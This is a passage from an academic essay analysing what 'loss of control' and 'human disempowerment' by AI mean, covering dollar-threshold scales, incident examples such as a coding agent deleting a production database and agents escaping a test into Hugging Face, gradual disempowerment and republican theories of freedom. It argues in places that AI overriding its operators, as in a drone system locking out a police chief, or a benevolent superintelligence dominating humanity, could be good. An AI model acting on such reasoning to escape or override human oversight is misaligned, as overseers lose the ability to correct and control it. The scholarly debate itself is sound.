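Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. They took the figure from a 2011 assessment of threats to US homeland security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted it for inflation. They classed eight of the scenarios as bounded loss of control and four as strict. They conclude that events below the line, including the deleted database, are not losses of control. The Hugging Face intrusion would presumably be a deviation too, unless its losses turned out to be above the line.

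This is useful to a government deciding which incidents to plan for, and Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact. But the literature they reviewed doesn't support $1.4 billion over other figures. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so a threshold of $100 million or $20 billion would have sorted them the same way. The 2011 assessment used $100 million for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system attacked a power grid and caused $500 million in losses, the attack would count as a national-level event under the $100 million threshold but only as a deviation under the $1.4 billion one.

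The choice of money as a measure causes more trouble than the choice of threshold. Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to price, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes, which they thought was close enough for their scenarios. Every scenario therefore has the same score for severity as for persistence. This would not work for every incident. A trading system that destroyed a trillion dollars of wealth in an hour would score high on persistence even if its owners then shut it down. A program that copied itself from server to server for fifty years, and that nobody could delete, might only slow each machine slightly, at a total cost of $50 million. It would count as a deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain, although in the ordinary sense of the words people would have lost control of it far more completely than of the trading system.

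The scale puts extinction, its highest level, at about $550 trillion, or roughly $69,000 for each person now alive. The thresholds in the state laws imply $20 million per person. Stix and colleagues had no established figure for an existential catastrophe and describe that boundary as illustrative. This doesn't mean they value a life at $69,000, but the low figure shows how little of what people fear about extinction a dollar amount can capture.

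They also counted only negative outcomes and left out human disempowerment, which they considered too uncertain, so the comfortable case isn't on the graph. If someone added it, it would land at the bottom, close to the deleted database, because everyone in it is richer than before. Stix and colleagues suggest that later researchers might measure severity by health or wellbeing instead of money. That would work better for pandemics, but the comfortable case would stay at the bottom, because the people in it are also healthy and content.

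### Who has lost control of what?

Some disagreements about lost control arise because people have different controllers in mind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines control as lost when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour. The international report requires the system to be outside "anyone's control". If a hobbyist downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and makes it do whatever he likes, the developer may have lost control under the first definition, but the second isn't met because the hobbyist still controls the model.

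The choice also affects which evidence is relevant. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 experimental studies of behaviour such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it but the experiments have serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability, and it covers models only up to mid-2025. They assessed only systems that seek power against their developers' wishes, and excluded cases in which people hand decisions over to AI. A reader who mainly fears such handovers would learn very little from the rating, however good the experiments were.

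Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, criticise most writers on the subject for never explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and to achieve them reliably. On this view, control depends on whether people can get what they want, and commanding an AI system is at most a means to that. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook.

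Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the goal must be plausibly attainable, so nobody has lost control just because they can't travel faster than light. The outcome must not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Success must not be a matter of chance, which rules out winning the lottery. Chin and colleagues argue that to satisfy these conditions, a person or group must be able to set and later change goals, observe what is happening, decide what to do and act. The person or group also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of an organisation must not work against each other. Control can fail at any of these points. If people flooded the courts with fake evidence made by AI, judges might no longer be able to decide cases properly, even though no AI system had gained power over the courts. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI systems far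 below superhuman ability can already cause people to lose control.

Control on this account is relative to who has it and at what level. The user of the coding agent lost control over what happened to the data, which is serious for a business but trivial for humanity. In the other incident, OpenAI failed to keep its agents inside a test and Hugging Face failed to keep intruders out, but Hugging Face could not have lost control of the agents because it had never controlled them. Neither incident took away humanity's ability to feed and govern itself. The logs can settle much of the question of whether control was lost at Hugging Face, once it is clear whose control is meant and over what.

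The definition still requires value judgements. Chin and colleagues deliberately let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. An engineer might call a machine reliable if it works 95% of the time, but there is no such figure for a government that wants policies its voters like. Somebody also has to decide which goals matter most. In the comfortable case, people set out to marry, travel and write novels, and mostly succeed, so the economist can say that they are in control. The political scientist can reply that food and safety now arrive whatever people do, and that nobody can set a goal for society as a whole. Both have applied the definition correctly, but at different levels. Chin and colleagues give no reason to prefer one level when deciding whether humanity has lost control, and it isn't clear what evidence could provide such a reason.

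### When losing control is good

All five definitions come from people who want to prevent a loss of control, but Chin and colleagues report that in 2022 the philosopher Sven Nyholm challenged the assumption that losing control is always bad. He pointed out that control can be direct or indirect, robust or fragile, and that its value depends on what is being controlled. Self-control is usually good, but control over another person, as in slavery, is not. Some kinds of control over AI systems might therefore not be good either. In reply, Vacek (2023) suggested that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

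Nyholm's point has force even if AI systems don't resemble slaves. Suppose a police chief orders the AI system that flies his armed drones to fire on a peaceful crowd. The system refuses, locks him out and lets him back in once everyone has gone home. For several hours he can neither direct it nor shut it down. Read literally, the EU code covers this case, and so does the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, since the system disobeys instructions and subverts oversight. Most people would still be glad it happened. Stix and colleagues would not count it as a loss-of-control scenario, because the outcome is good. RAND's definition would cover it only if the refusal was "potentially catastrophic".

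A supporter of strict human control could say that the refusal was still dangerous. A system that can override a murderous order can also override a sensible one, and nobody yet knows how to build a system that reliably tells the difference. This seems right, and evidence about how often such systems misjudge orders would help us decide how much independence to give them. But this is an argument for keeping control because of what usually follows from losing it. Someone who believes that armed force must always answer to a human official, even a bad one, has a different objection, which would apply even if the drones never misjudged an order.

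### Pilots and bank angles

Airlines define a similar kind of trouble much less contentiously. Ransbury and Kochan (2011), in *Pilot Project*, quote the definition of an "upset" from the industry's training guide of the time. An aircraft is in an upset if it unintentionally pitches more than 25 degrees nose up or 10 degrees nose down, or banks more than 45 degrees. An investigator can read these angles from a flight recorder without making a value judgement. An aircraft within those limits is also in an upset if its airspeed is "inappropriate for the conditions". An upset is not quite the same as a loss of control, which can lead to an upset or result from one.

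"Inappropriate" causes little trouble here, although it looks like an evaluative word. An aircraft that flies too slowly can stall, meaning that the flow of air over its wings breaks down. Ransbury and Kochan attribute nearly half of fatal loss-of-control accidents to stalls. Physics and the accident record largely determine which speeds are inappropriate, because the pilots, the passengers and the airline all want the aircraft to stay in the air and land safely.

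That shared purpose also makes the angles acceptable. They mark the limits of normal airline flying, in which most commercial pilots spend more than 99% of their careers. Someone who thought the limit for banking should be 40 degrees could argue from accidents and training costs, and nobody would suspect them of wanting a different kind of flight. An aerobatic pilot does want a different kind of flight and often banks past 45 degrees on purpose, which the definition excludes with the word "unintentionally".

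Barrett and colleagues apply a method from safety engineering that would give AI systems similar limits. Under this method, a system is safe while it stays within set constraints, and control has been lost if it leaves them. But to set the constraints, analysts must first list the losses they want to prevent, which might include extinction, economic collapse or authoritarian rule. The list is easy to write for a coding agent, because its maker and users can agree that it must never delete a production database without permission, and they can count how often it does.

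Nobody has an equally obvious limit for AI systems that advise a government on taxes and spending. Suppose a country counted its ministers as in control as long as they rejected at least 5% of the systems' recommendations. Ministers would fail this test if they accepted nearly every recommendation because the advice was excellent, but they could pass it by rejecting one in twenty at random. Researchers could study whether countries that passed were richer, fairer or more stable than those that didn't, but they would still have to decide which of these results to look for, and whether it matters that humans made the decisions if the results are the same.

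## Is a comfortable but powerless humanity disempowered?

The economist and the political scientist who disagreed about the comfortable case were arguing about both whether humanity in 2075 is disempowered and whether that would be bad. The economist could concede that humans have lost their power and still think they are better off without it. People who debate AI risk often treat the two questions as one, because "disempowered" sounds like a complaint. An argument that shows only a loss of power can then seem to show a disaster.

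### Three ways to lose power

Bales starts by distinguishing power over people from power to do things. One person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do what she otherwise wouldn't. This does not always disempower her. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent to this, and the coach uses the authority to improve their skills, careers and wellbeing. It would be odd to say that this coach disempowers them.

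For Bales, power over someone is domination when it is illegitimate, even if the holder never uses it. He mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to those interests.

Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Bales concentrates on the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. Someone who loses this capacity suffers incapacitation. Humanity as a species suffers disenfranchisement when humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement comes in degrees. A world under a single human dictator would not count as disenfranchised, because a human would still be deciding.

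In the comfortable case, humanity is disenfranchised or nearly so. The economist might object that parliaments still give advice and the AI systems often take it. An adviser whose advice is usually taken can have more influence than a legislator who is usually outvoted. But if the systems accept only recommendations they would have adopted anyway, the parliaments have no influence. A researcher could investigate this by comparing the systems' plans before and after each debate.

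It is less clear whether the systems dominate people. They can override anybody, as the coach can override a player, but a player can leave the team. Allen mentions a strict view, on which anyone who holds power over people dominates them unless the power is used in order to benefit them, and a looser view, on which there is no domination if they do in fact benefit. Suppose the systems keep people healthy only because healthy people are easier to manage. This is domination only on the strict view. Bales prefers that view, but he would weigh the harm of being dominated against any good that came with it.

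Incapacitation seems not to apply, since people in the comfortable case can still build good private lives. The exception would be anyone who needs a public life to live well, as Aristotle thought everyone did. Someone who wants a large garden loses nothing, but a woman with the talents of a great finance minister loses the life she would have chosen, even if she can still write pamphlets about tax and hope that the AI systems read them.

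### Power that nobody loses

Bales rejects the argument that humans will probably lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain is always another's loss. The argument uses "power" in two senses. If power means domination, one party's gain is another's loss, because nobody can dominate without having someone to dominate. But people usually expect AI systems to seek power because money, energy and computers help with almost any goal, and those resources give them the power to do things. One party can gain that kind of power without anyone else losing it. If a researcher cures cancer, she becomes rich and can do more than before, and her patients can do more too.

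Anyone who predicts disempowerment therefore has to explain how AI systems would get from one kind of power to the other. Bales describes two routes. The systems might use their abilities to gain power over people, either to direct people's labour or to prevent interference, or they might acquire resources that people need. Acquiring resources need not leave people with less, since a new mining technique can give everybody more metal, but two parties cannot both use the same field. Much depends on whether the systems have goals so ambitious that more resources are always better.

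Even then, the systems might prefer trade to force, since people who are attacked may fight back. Bales also points out that weak systems couldn't control humans, while extremely capable ones might neither benefit from human labour nor be threatened by human resistance. The motives for ruling people may exist only between these extremes, in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone". He leaves open whether such a zone exists.

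The two observers mean different things by "power". The economist is thinking mainly of power to do things, and the political scientist mainly of power over people. Humans and AI systems can both gain the first kind, for example by getting richer, but they cannot both have the final say over an army.

### A small share of a large economy

The philosopher Leonard Dung has argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, meaning that humanity will permanently be unable to determine its own future. Extinction would be one example. He compares the others to the position of chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human goals they cannot influence. Taken literally, his definition includes a humanity that lives comfortably but has no power over its future.

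An online commenter complained that Dung's definition lumps together two very different worlds, one where humans earn less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living and are generally treated well, and one where AI systems keep humans in perpetual poverty and oppression. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the population stayed the same, 1% of world income would still make the average person ten times as rich as today. The commenter thought the prosperous world was acceptable and more or less what AI would bring by default, while the oppressive world was much worse and less likely. He objected that Dung could argue for a broad range of outcomes, some of them good, and then imply that his own prediction was of something bad.

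Dung agreed that he could have explained the term more clearly, and said he had mainly meant oppression or extinction. He thought the ambiguity mattered at only one step of his argument, the claim that a powerful AI system with the wrong goals would try to disempower humanity. Somebody who expects such systems to compromise with humans should indeed think the prosperous world much more likely than the oppressive one. This is a fair reply, but the step is important. A system could have good reason to escape human control but no reason to keep anybody poor, so an argument that it would try to escape does not show that it would keep people poor.

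In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) name something close to the commenter's two worlds. They call humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In their scenario, companies, governments and audiences gradually replace people with machines that are cheaper or better, and no AI system has to seize anything. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They expect strikes, boycotts and votes to lose much of their force too once that need ends.

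Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural version to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In the political version, crime and corruption might fall and elections continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to draft laws and even to find out what the law is. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

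The comfortable case looks like relative disempowerment, though the boundary between relative and absolute disempowerment does not depend only on comfort. Kulveit and colleagues also call disempowerment absolute when humans cannot take a meaningful part in economic decisions at any level, which could be true even of people who are very well fed. They compare such humans to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in systems they neither understand nor influence.

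Their judgements of relative disempowerment also vary. They say it is not obviously bad in itself in culture, although people would be less able to steer their culture. In the economy, they call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. The economist need not accept that, but she should take more notice of their point that governments living on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI systems produced a government's revenue, it might eventually stop keeping its people comfortable. She can use evidence from oil states to estimate how long the comfort is likely to last, but not to settle whether it would be bad for people to stay rich but have no influence.

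### Kind masters and good despots

The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom supports the political scientist most directly. On this theory, a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, because he can do it only while the master remains kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes a similar example of Pettit's, in which a rider gives a horse free rein and the horse goes where it likes only as long as the rider allows it. Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the people who suffer it have no control over it, even if it is for their own good.

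In the comfortable case, people could marry or write novels only as long as the AI allowed it. Luck discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who uses Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity, whether or not it ever interfered with anybody. Citizens can tolerate a powerful government partly because they could overthrow it in the end, and Sparrow doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligence.

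Pettit also holds that only an agent, either a person or an organised group, can dominate. A market can ruin people without dominating them. This makes his account hard to apply if the comfortable case comes about through the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which requires no deliberate scheme. Millions of AI systems might each do a narrow job, with none of them in charge. Humans would have lost their influence, but it would be hard to identify an agent that dominated them.

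In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacks the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if only people could be sure of a good despot. He grants for the sake of argument that the despot has good intentions and "superhuman mental activity", but argues that people who cannot affect public decisions have little reason to think about them, so their minds and sympathies narrow to their private affairs. Mill also considers a despot who permits free debate. When public opinion turns against such a ruler, he must either give way, and so stop being a despot, or overrule the public and make enemies of them. The advisory parliaments of the comfortable case would face the same problem the first time they cared deeply about something and the systems refused.

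Evidence could test part of Mill's argument. If people under AI government turned out to be as curious, inventive and public-spirited as people who govern themselves, that would undermine much of his case, although somebody would have to decide which traits to look for. The same finding would not weaken Pettit's argument, because he considers the kindly master's slave unfree, however curious and inventive the slave may be.

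The economist Amartya Sen separates a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her ability to pursue whatever goals she values. In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985, he stresses that these goals need not benefit her. For a campaigner who has spent thirty years trying to end factory farming, a larger house is no substitute for success. In the comfortable case, her well-being is high and she has plenty of agency in her private life, but she has almost no agency over the cause she cares about most.

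Sen only partly supports the political scientist, because he also distinguishes controlling a decision oneself from having it go as one would have chosen. If the AI systems abolished factory farming because that was what people wanted on reflection, the campaigner would get her result without having any control over it. The political scientist would then have to explain why control matters as well as the result. Pettit could say that the systems might have refused, and Mill could say that people improve by running their own affairs.

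### Why the loss might not matter

Welfarists believe that how good an outcome is depends only on how well individual lives go. A welfarist can accept that humanity has lost its power but think this matters only if it makes somebody's life worse. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, seems to have had something like this in mind when he said, as Luck reports, that people want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them.

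Welfarism alone does not show that the economist is right, because welfarists disagree about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure counts, there is little wrong with the comfortable case. If people's lives go better when they get what they want, then everyone who wants humanity to govern itself is worse off in that respect, and a survey could estimate how many people want this. Some welfarists also think autonomy is good for people whether or not they want it. To be confident that nothing important is missing, the economist needs a theory of well-being in which self-government counts for very little.

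She could appeal instead to willing delegation. Patients let surgeons decide where to cut, and parliaments let central banks set interest rates. Few people would say that patients are disempowered by being unconscious during an operation they asked for. If people chose AI government because it governed better, overruling them to protect human power would seem to disregard their own use of that power.

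A patient can change surgeons, and a parliament can rewrite the central bank's mandate, but this arrangement cannot be undone. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can legitimately sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. Children born after the handover also did not agree to it. The economist can reply that every generation inherits borders, debts and constitutions that it did not choose. That is true, but most generations have had some way to change them.

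Her hardest question for the political scientist is how much power ordinary people had to lose. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated in 2012 that a voter in the 2008 US presidential election had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. Billions of people live in countries where their votes count for less, or where they can't vote at all. If someone's influence over civilisation falls from almost nothing to nothing while their income rises fivefold, calling them disempowered seems strained.

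But the same reasoning would imply that British rule did not disempower Indians. A farmer in Bihar in 1930 had practically no influence over the government in Delhi, and independence hardly improved his chances of getting any. Indians as a people still gained a great deal of power in 1947. A group can have power even if no member's share is large enough to notice. The economist might answer that independence mattered because the British had governed India badly, whereas the AI systems govern well. She would then be arguing that humanity's loss of power isn't bad, not that humanity has kept its power.

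### Changing one feature at a time

The table shows how different views judge the comfortable case and four variations on it. The first row is the original case, and each later row changes one feature of it. The hedonist is a welfarist who thinks only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes. The last column gives the verdict of someone who thinks giving up power is acceptable if people do it willingly.

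| Version of the case | Is humanity disenfranchised? | Are people dominated, on Pettit's view? | Is it bad, for a hedonist? | Is it bad, for a believer in willing delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | Almost entirely | Yes | No | Depends on whether people agreed |
| Every adult agreed to it in 2050 | Almost entirely | Yes | No | Not for those who agreed; disputed for their children |
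| A majority vote can end it at any time | Much less | No, if the vote is effective | No | Probably not |
| The systems are kind only because it is convenient | Almost entirely | Yes | Not yet | Depends on whether people knew |
| Five hundred humans command the systems | No | Yes | Depends on the five hundred | Depends on whether people agreed |

Consent matters most to someone who believes in delegation and not at all to Pettit, who thinks a slave who signed a contract is still a slave. Someone whose model of legitimate power is the basketball coach might change her mind about the adults of 2050, but the players' consent does not cover their children. Humanity remains disenfranchised after the vote, even though the vote may have been the most influential decision humans ever made.

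If people could reverse the arrangement, Pettit's verdict would change, because the systems would then resemble a civil service that voters can dismiss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also treat reversibility as decisive. They define permanent disempowerment as permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it, even if people survive and prosper. On this definition, people can delegate a great deal without supervising every decision, as long as they can still challenge and revise the arrangement.

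Mill's worry bears on what counts as "realistic". Suppose that by 2075 no human has run an electricity grid or drafted a budget for forty years. Voters could dismiss the AI systems and have no electricity the next day. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that humans might keep formal authority after losing effective influence, and accept that calling such a loss existential requires judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Two people could agree that returning to human government would cause six months of blackouts and still disagree about whether it was a realistic option. The hedonist would see no difference in anyone's daily life, though she might value the vote as insurance.

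Suppose the systems have no concern for people and keep them comfortable only because this is the easiest way to prevent sabotage. Daily life looks the same as before. Pettit's verdict also stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the master's motives. On the strict view that Allen mentions, this is clearly domination. The hedonist has no complaint about the present but should worry about what will happen if sabotage becomes impossible. If the systems then let people go hungry, the result is incapacitation, which is bad on all these views.

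If five hundred humans command the systems, such as executives and officers who happened to hold the right positions when the systems took over, humanity is no longer disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because humans are shaping civilisation again. Yet the other eight billion have no more influence than before. Bales recognises that a group who used AI to seize power would disempower everyone else. The species would have kept its power although nearly all its members had none, so it makes sense to ask who "humanity" is before agreeing that it has been disempowered.

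For Pettit, people have only changed masters. The hedonist's judgement depends on what the five hundred are like, and many people would trust them less than they trusted the systems. Anyone who objects to the comfortable case because no human is in charge has to explain why five hundred unaccountable humans would be better. One possible reason is that human rulers eventually die or quarrel, which gives everyone else a chance to regain power, but this is again an argument about reversibility.

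### Disempowered and none the worse for it

Luck largely agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity, but he denies that this loss of power must be bad. He imagines a future in which technology has made humans so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. An AI system that could never act against human interests would have to let them do it, whereas a system that could do so might stop them. Luck thinks the future with the second system is better, even though it is the one in which humans are dominated. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with having a ruler who would interfere only when it was right.

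Luck also compares the system to God. If it is always bad to be under the power of a benevolent superior, people should hope that God does not exist, which Luck expects many to find hard to accept. He also compares the system to parents, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children could not have adequate care and intimacy if their parents had no arbitrary power over them. He grants that adults differ from children in important ways and is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

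Luck's alien example shows that domination can prevent something worse, and a republican can accept this with little change to their view. It doesn't show that the lost freedom was worthless, and Luck himself says that the value of interfering has to be weighed against that loss. In the comfortable case, humans were not about to do anything monstrous, so the argument justifies the systems' power only as a precaution. People would also have to trust the systems to judge when interference was right, and could not overrule them if they disagreed.

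Another reason to accept a loss of human power is that AI systems might have their own claim to power. When apartheid ended, white South Africans lost their monopoly on political power, and few people now think this wronged them. Bales suggests that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have most of the influence in a shared society. He adds that this would not mean people should want to create such a society. Someone could therefore regret the loss of human power and still think it would be wrong to reverse it.

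All these positions assume that people can decide whether humanity is disempowered before asking whether that is bad. Bales doubts this. He describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans have a say in almost nothing that happens. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, but acknowledges that some people would refuse to call it disempowerment, since humans can still create a flourishing civilisation of their own. He finds it hard to separate the question of whether the word applies from the question of whether the outcome is bad, because the worse such an outcome is, the more reasonable it becomes to call it disempowerment.

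If he is right, the economist cannot simply say "disempowered, but fine", because her belief that it is fine is also a reason not to use the word "disempowered". She could avoid this by saying only that humanity is disenfranchised, which she can check by asking who influences the large decisions, without deciding whether the result is good. Bales's other two terms do require value judgements. Applying "domination", which he acknowledges is a thick concept, requires a view about which power is legitimate, and applying "incapacitation" requires a view about what a flourishing life contains.

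## Are these concepts thick or essentially contested?

Even a complete description of the comfortable case will not settle whether humanity is disempowered if people must first decide whether the outcome is bad. Philosophers have studied two kinds of concept that could cause this problem. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", seem both to describe and to evaluate, while essentially contested concepts, such as "democracy", are subject to endless disputes about their proper use. A concept may be both or neither. The difference matters to anyone writing a law or a forecasting question, because removing the evaluation from a word would not necessarily stop people from arguing about how to use it.

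### Pulling description and evaluation apart

On Bernard Williams's account, thick concepts are guided by the world and guide action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they tend to have a point only within a particular outlook. "Lewd" is useful to people who think sexual display should have limits, and those who reject that morality usually avoid the word. "Disempowered" may work in a similar way. A medieval villager who believed God had chosen the king might have seen no point in asking whether the king disempowered the village.

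Many twentieth-century philosophers, including G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare, thought they could analyse every thick concept as a description plus a thin evaluation such as "good" or "wrong". A slur such as "Kraut" seems to work this way. It applies to Germans and adds contempt, and someone who felt no contempt could still predict whom a bigot would use it for, just by knowing who is German.

John McDowell argued that the important ethical words are different, because no purely descriptive part covers the same cases as the whole word. If "cruel" were a complete description with a condemnation attached, somebody who didn't understand why people object to cruelty could still learn the description and predict which new acts people would call cruel. But McDowell thought an outsider couldn't predict how a community will use its word for a virtue without at least trying to make sense of what its members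 admire. Many philosophers have taken his argument to show that description and evaluation are fused in thick concepts.

*From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) quotes two examples from Hilary Putnam that illustrate McDowell's point. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. An outsider who had learned "cruel" as "causes great pain" would get both cases wrong.

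An outsider would have similar trouble with "domination". Suppose an alien with no interest in who rules whom recorded every case in which one person could make another do something. Its list would include both slaveholders and a basketball coach whose players consent to his authority and benefit from it. To leave out the coach, the alien would have to understand why people accept some kinds of power and resent others.

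Elstein and Hurka accept that the outsider would fail, but deny that this proves description and evaluation are inseparable. They argue that McDowell and Williams considered only the simplest analysis, in which the description alone fixes what the word covers, and that a description can also be incomplete. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good because of some feature of how it shares things out, without specifying the feature. An egalitarian thinks the feature is equality, while someone else thinks it is people getting what they deserve. The two share a concept but disagree about which distributions it fits. But someone who called an act of kindness to a stranger "distributively just" would be misusing the term.

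A description can also contain a second evaluation. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, courage involves accepting harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth their deaths, but a man who dies to keep a robber from taking his nickel is foolhardy. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without knowing which goals are worth dying for. The analysis still keeps description and evaluation separate, because it uses only descriptions and thin words such as "good".

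Jonathan Dancy had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, arguing that any descriptive meaning could stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree, but point out that the neutral concept would cover too much. Without its evaluation, "distributively just" would apply to every distribution, including unjust ones. This seems a good answer to McDowell's argument, although Elstein and Hurka don't claim to have shown that every thick concept can be analysed this way.

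Their analysis also fits two of Bales's three senses of disempowerment. His definition of incapacitation includes an evaluation, "flourishing", within the description, just as the analysis of courage includes worthwhile goals. His definition of domination includes "illegitimate" in the same way. A researcher could therefore measure who can override whom, and say exactly where a judgement about legitimacy is needed.

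### Evaluation without evaluative meaning

Pekka Väyrynen rejects the assumption, shared by McDowell, Elstein and Hurka, that a thick word's evaluation is part of its meaning. In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), he argues that people who use thick words normally imply an evaluation, but that even "cruel" and "courageous" are not evaluative in meaning. Part of his evidence is how people avoid words they find objectionable. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display will be reluctant to say that a dance is lewd, to say that it isn't, or to ask whether it is, because all three suggest that lewdness would be a fault. If the condemnation were simply part of what "the dance is lewd" asserts, denying the sentence should remove it.

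Väyrynen (2014), in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, gives an example of how a description can imply praise. An estate agent who says that a house gets as much direct sunlight as possible is recommending it, because most buyers want sun. A painter who needs a studio out of direct sunlight will take the same description as a warning. The painter and the other buyers understand the words in the same way, so the praise comes from what people usually want rather than from what the words mean.

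He says something similar about "painful". Someone who denies that a painful experience is bad may well be mistaken, but hasn't necessarily misunderstood the word. This suggests a test for other words. If someone can apply a word but deny the evaluation without contradicting themselves, the evaluation is probably not part of the word's meaning.

The test is easy to misuse because a sentence can sound appalling without contradicting itself. "Ten million people died in agony, and it was in no way bad" expresses a monstrous opinion, but listeners understand it. It therefore helps to ask whether somebody with an unusual opinion would use the word being tested. If they would refuse to, the evaluation is more likely to be part of the word's meaning than if they would use it and add that they didn't mind.

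It also matters which evaluation the speaker denies. "The judge punished him, and rightly so" makes sense even though punishment is supposed to be unpleasant for the person punished. Being able to add "rightly so" therefore shows only that a word doesn't condemn something overall. Adding "in no way bad" is a stricter test, because it rules out even a justified harm.

### Catastrophe, loss of control and disempowerment

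"It was a catastrophe, and in no way bad" does sound contradictory. Someone who welcomed the peaceful extinction of humanity would deny that it was a catastrophe, and would hardly call it a catastrophe with nothing bad about it. Denying that a flood was a catastrophe withdraws the condemnation, just as denying that it was terrible does, whereas denying that something is lewd does not.

It seems fairly safe to conclude that "catastrophe" is evaluative in its ordinary meaning, despite some apparent exceptions. An asteroid impact that was lucky for mammals can still be called a catastrophe because it was bad for the dinosaurs. The "ultraviolet catastrophe" in physics, a false prediction that hot objects would give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, wasn't bad for anyone, but this is a technical name rather than an ordinary use of the word.

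"Catastrophe" isn't very thick, however. Elstein and Hurka's idea of an incomplete description suggests that an event is a catastrophe if it is extremely bad because of the scale of some loss, with the kind of loss left unspecified. That would explain how legislators could define the loss as deaths and dollars, and philosophers as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, without either group misusing the word.

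The legal term works differently, and an argument Philippa Foot made in 1958 helps explain why. She claimed that people can deduce an evaluation from plain facts. If a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, it follows that the remark is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. A common reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, applies the same reasoning to "lewd". If a dance is an overt sexual display, it would follow that the dance is lewd and therefore bad in some way. But plenty of people accept that description of a dance and see nothing bad about it. On this reply, they have to accept at most that the dance is lewd in a sense that carries no condemnation.

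California's SB 53 defines which facts make a risk "catastrophic", so applying the legal term does not in itself condemn anything. Suppose an AI model, acting on its own, might hack into an empty nerve-gas factory and cause $2 billion of damage. This could count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and a lawyer could say so while adding that the world would be better off without the factory. Evidence can settle whether the legal term applies because the legislature has already decided which losses count.

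"They lost control of the system, and it was in no way bad" doesn't sound contradictory. Most people would say that the police chief in the earlier example lost control of his armed drones when they refused to fire on a peaceful crowd, and would be glad that he did. People who are cheering for the rebels also say that a dictator has lost control of his capital. "Lost" need not suggest that anything bad has happened, since a passenger can lose her fear of flying.

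The ordinary phrase "loss of control" is therefore very probably not evaluative in meaning. It sounds bad because people usually want control over powerful machines. But a published definition can add an evaluation that the phrase doesn't have. RAND's definition, for example, requires that oversight fail to "adequately constrain" a system, and deciding what counts as adequate is a value judgement.

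"Disempowered" is harder to classify, but calling a loss of power "disempowerment" does not seem to condemn it overall. "The court disempowered the generals, and rightly so" is unremarkable. "Humanity was disempowered, and rightly so" is startling, but mostly because few people would agree with it. Bales leaves open whether some disempowerment of humanity might be desirable, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from the loss of democratic control.

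The stricter test gives a less clear result. A king who never wanted the crown might be delighted when parliament abolishes the monarchy. He has lost his power, but people would be more likely to call him relieved than disempowered. This may be because "disempowered" means that the loss is a setback for the person, or because people merely assume so, since most people who lose power wanted to keep it.

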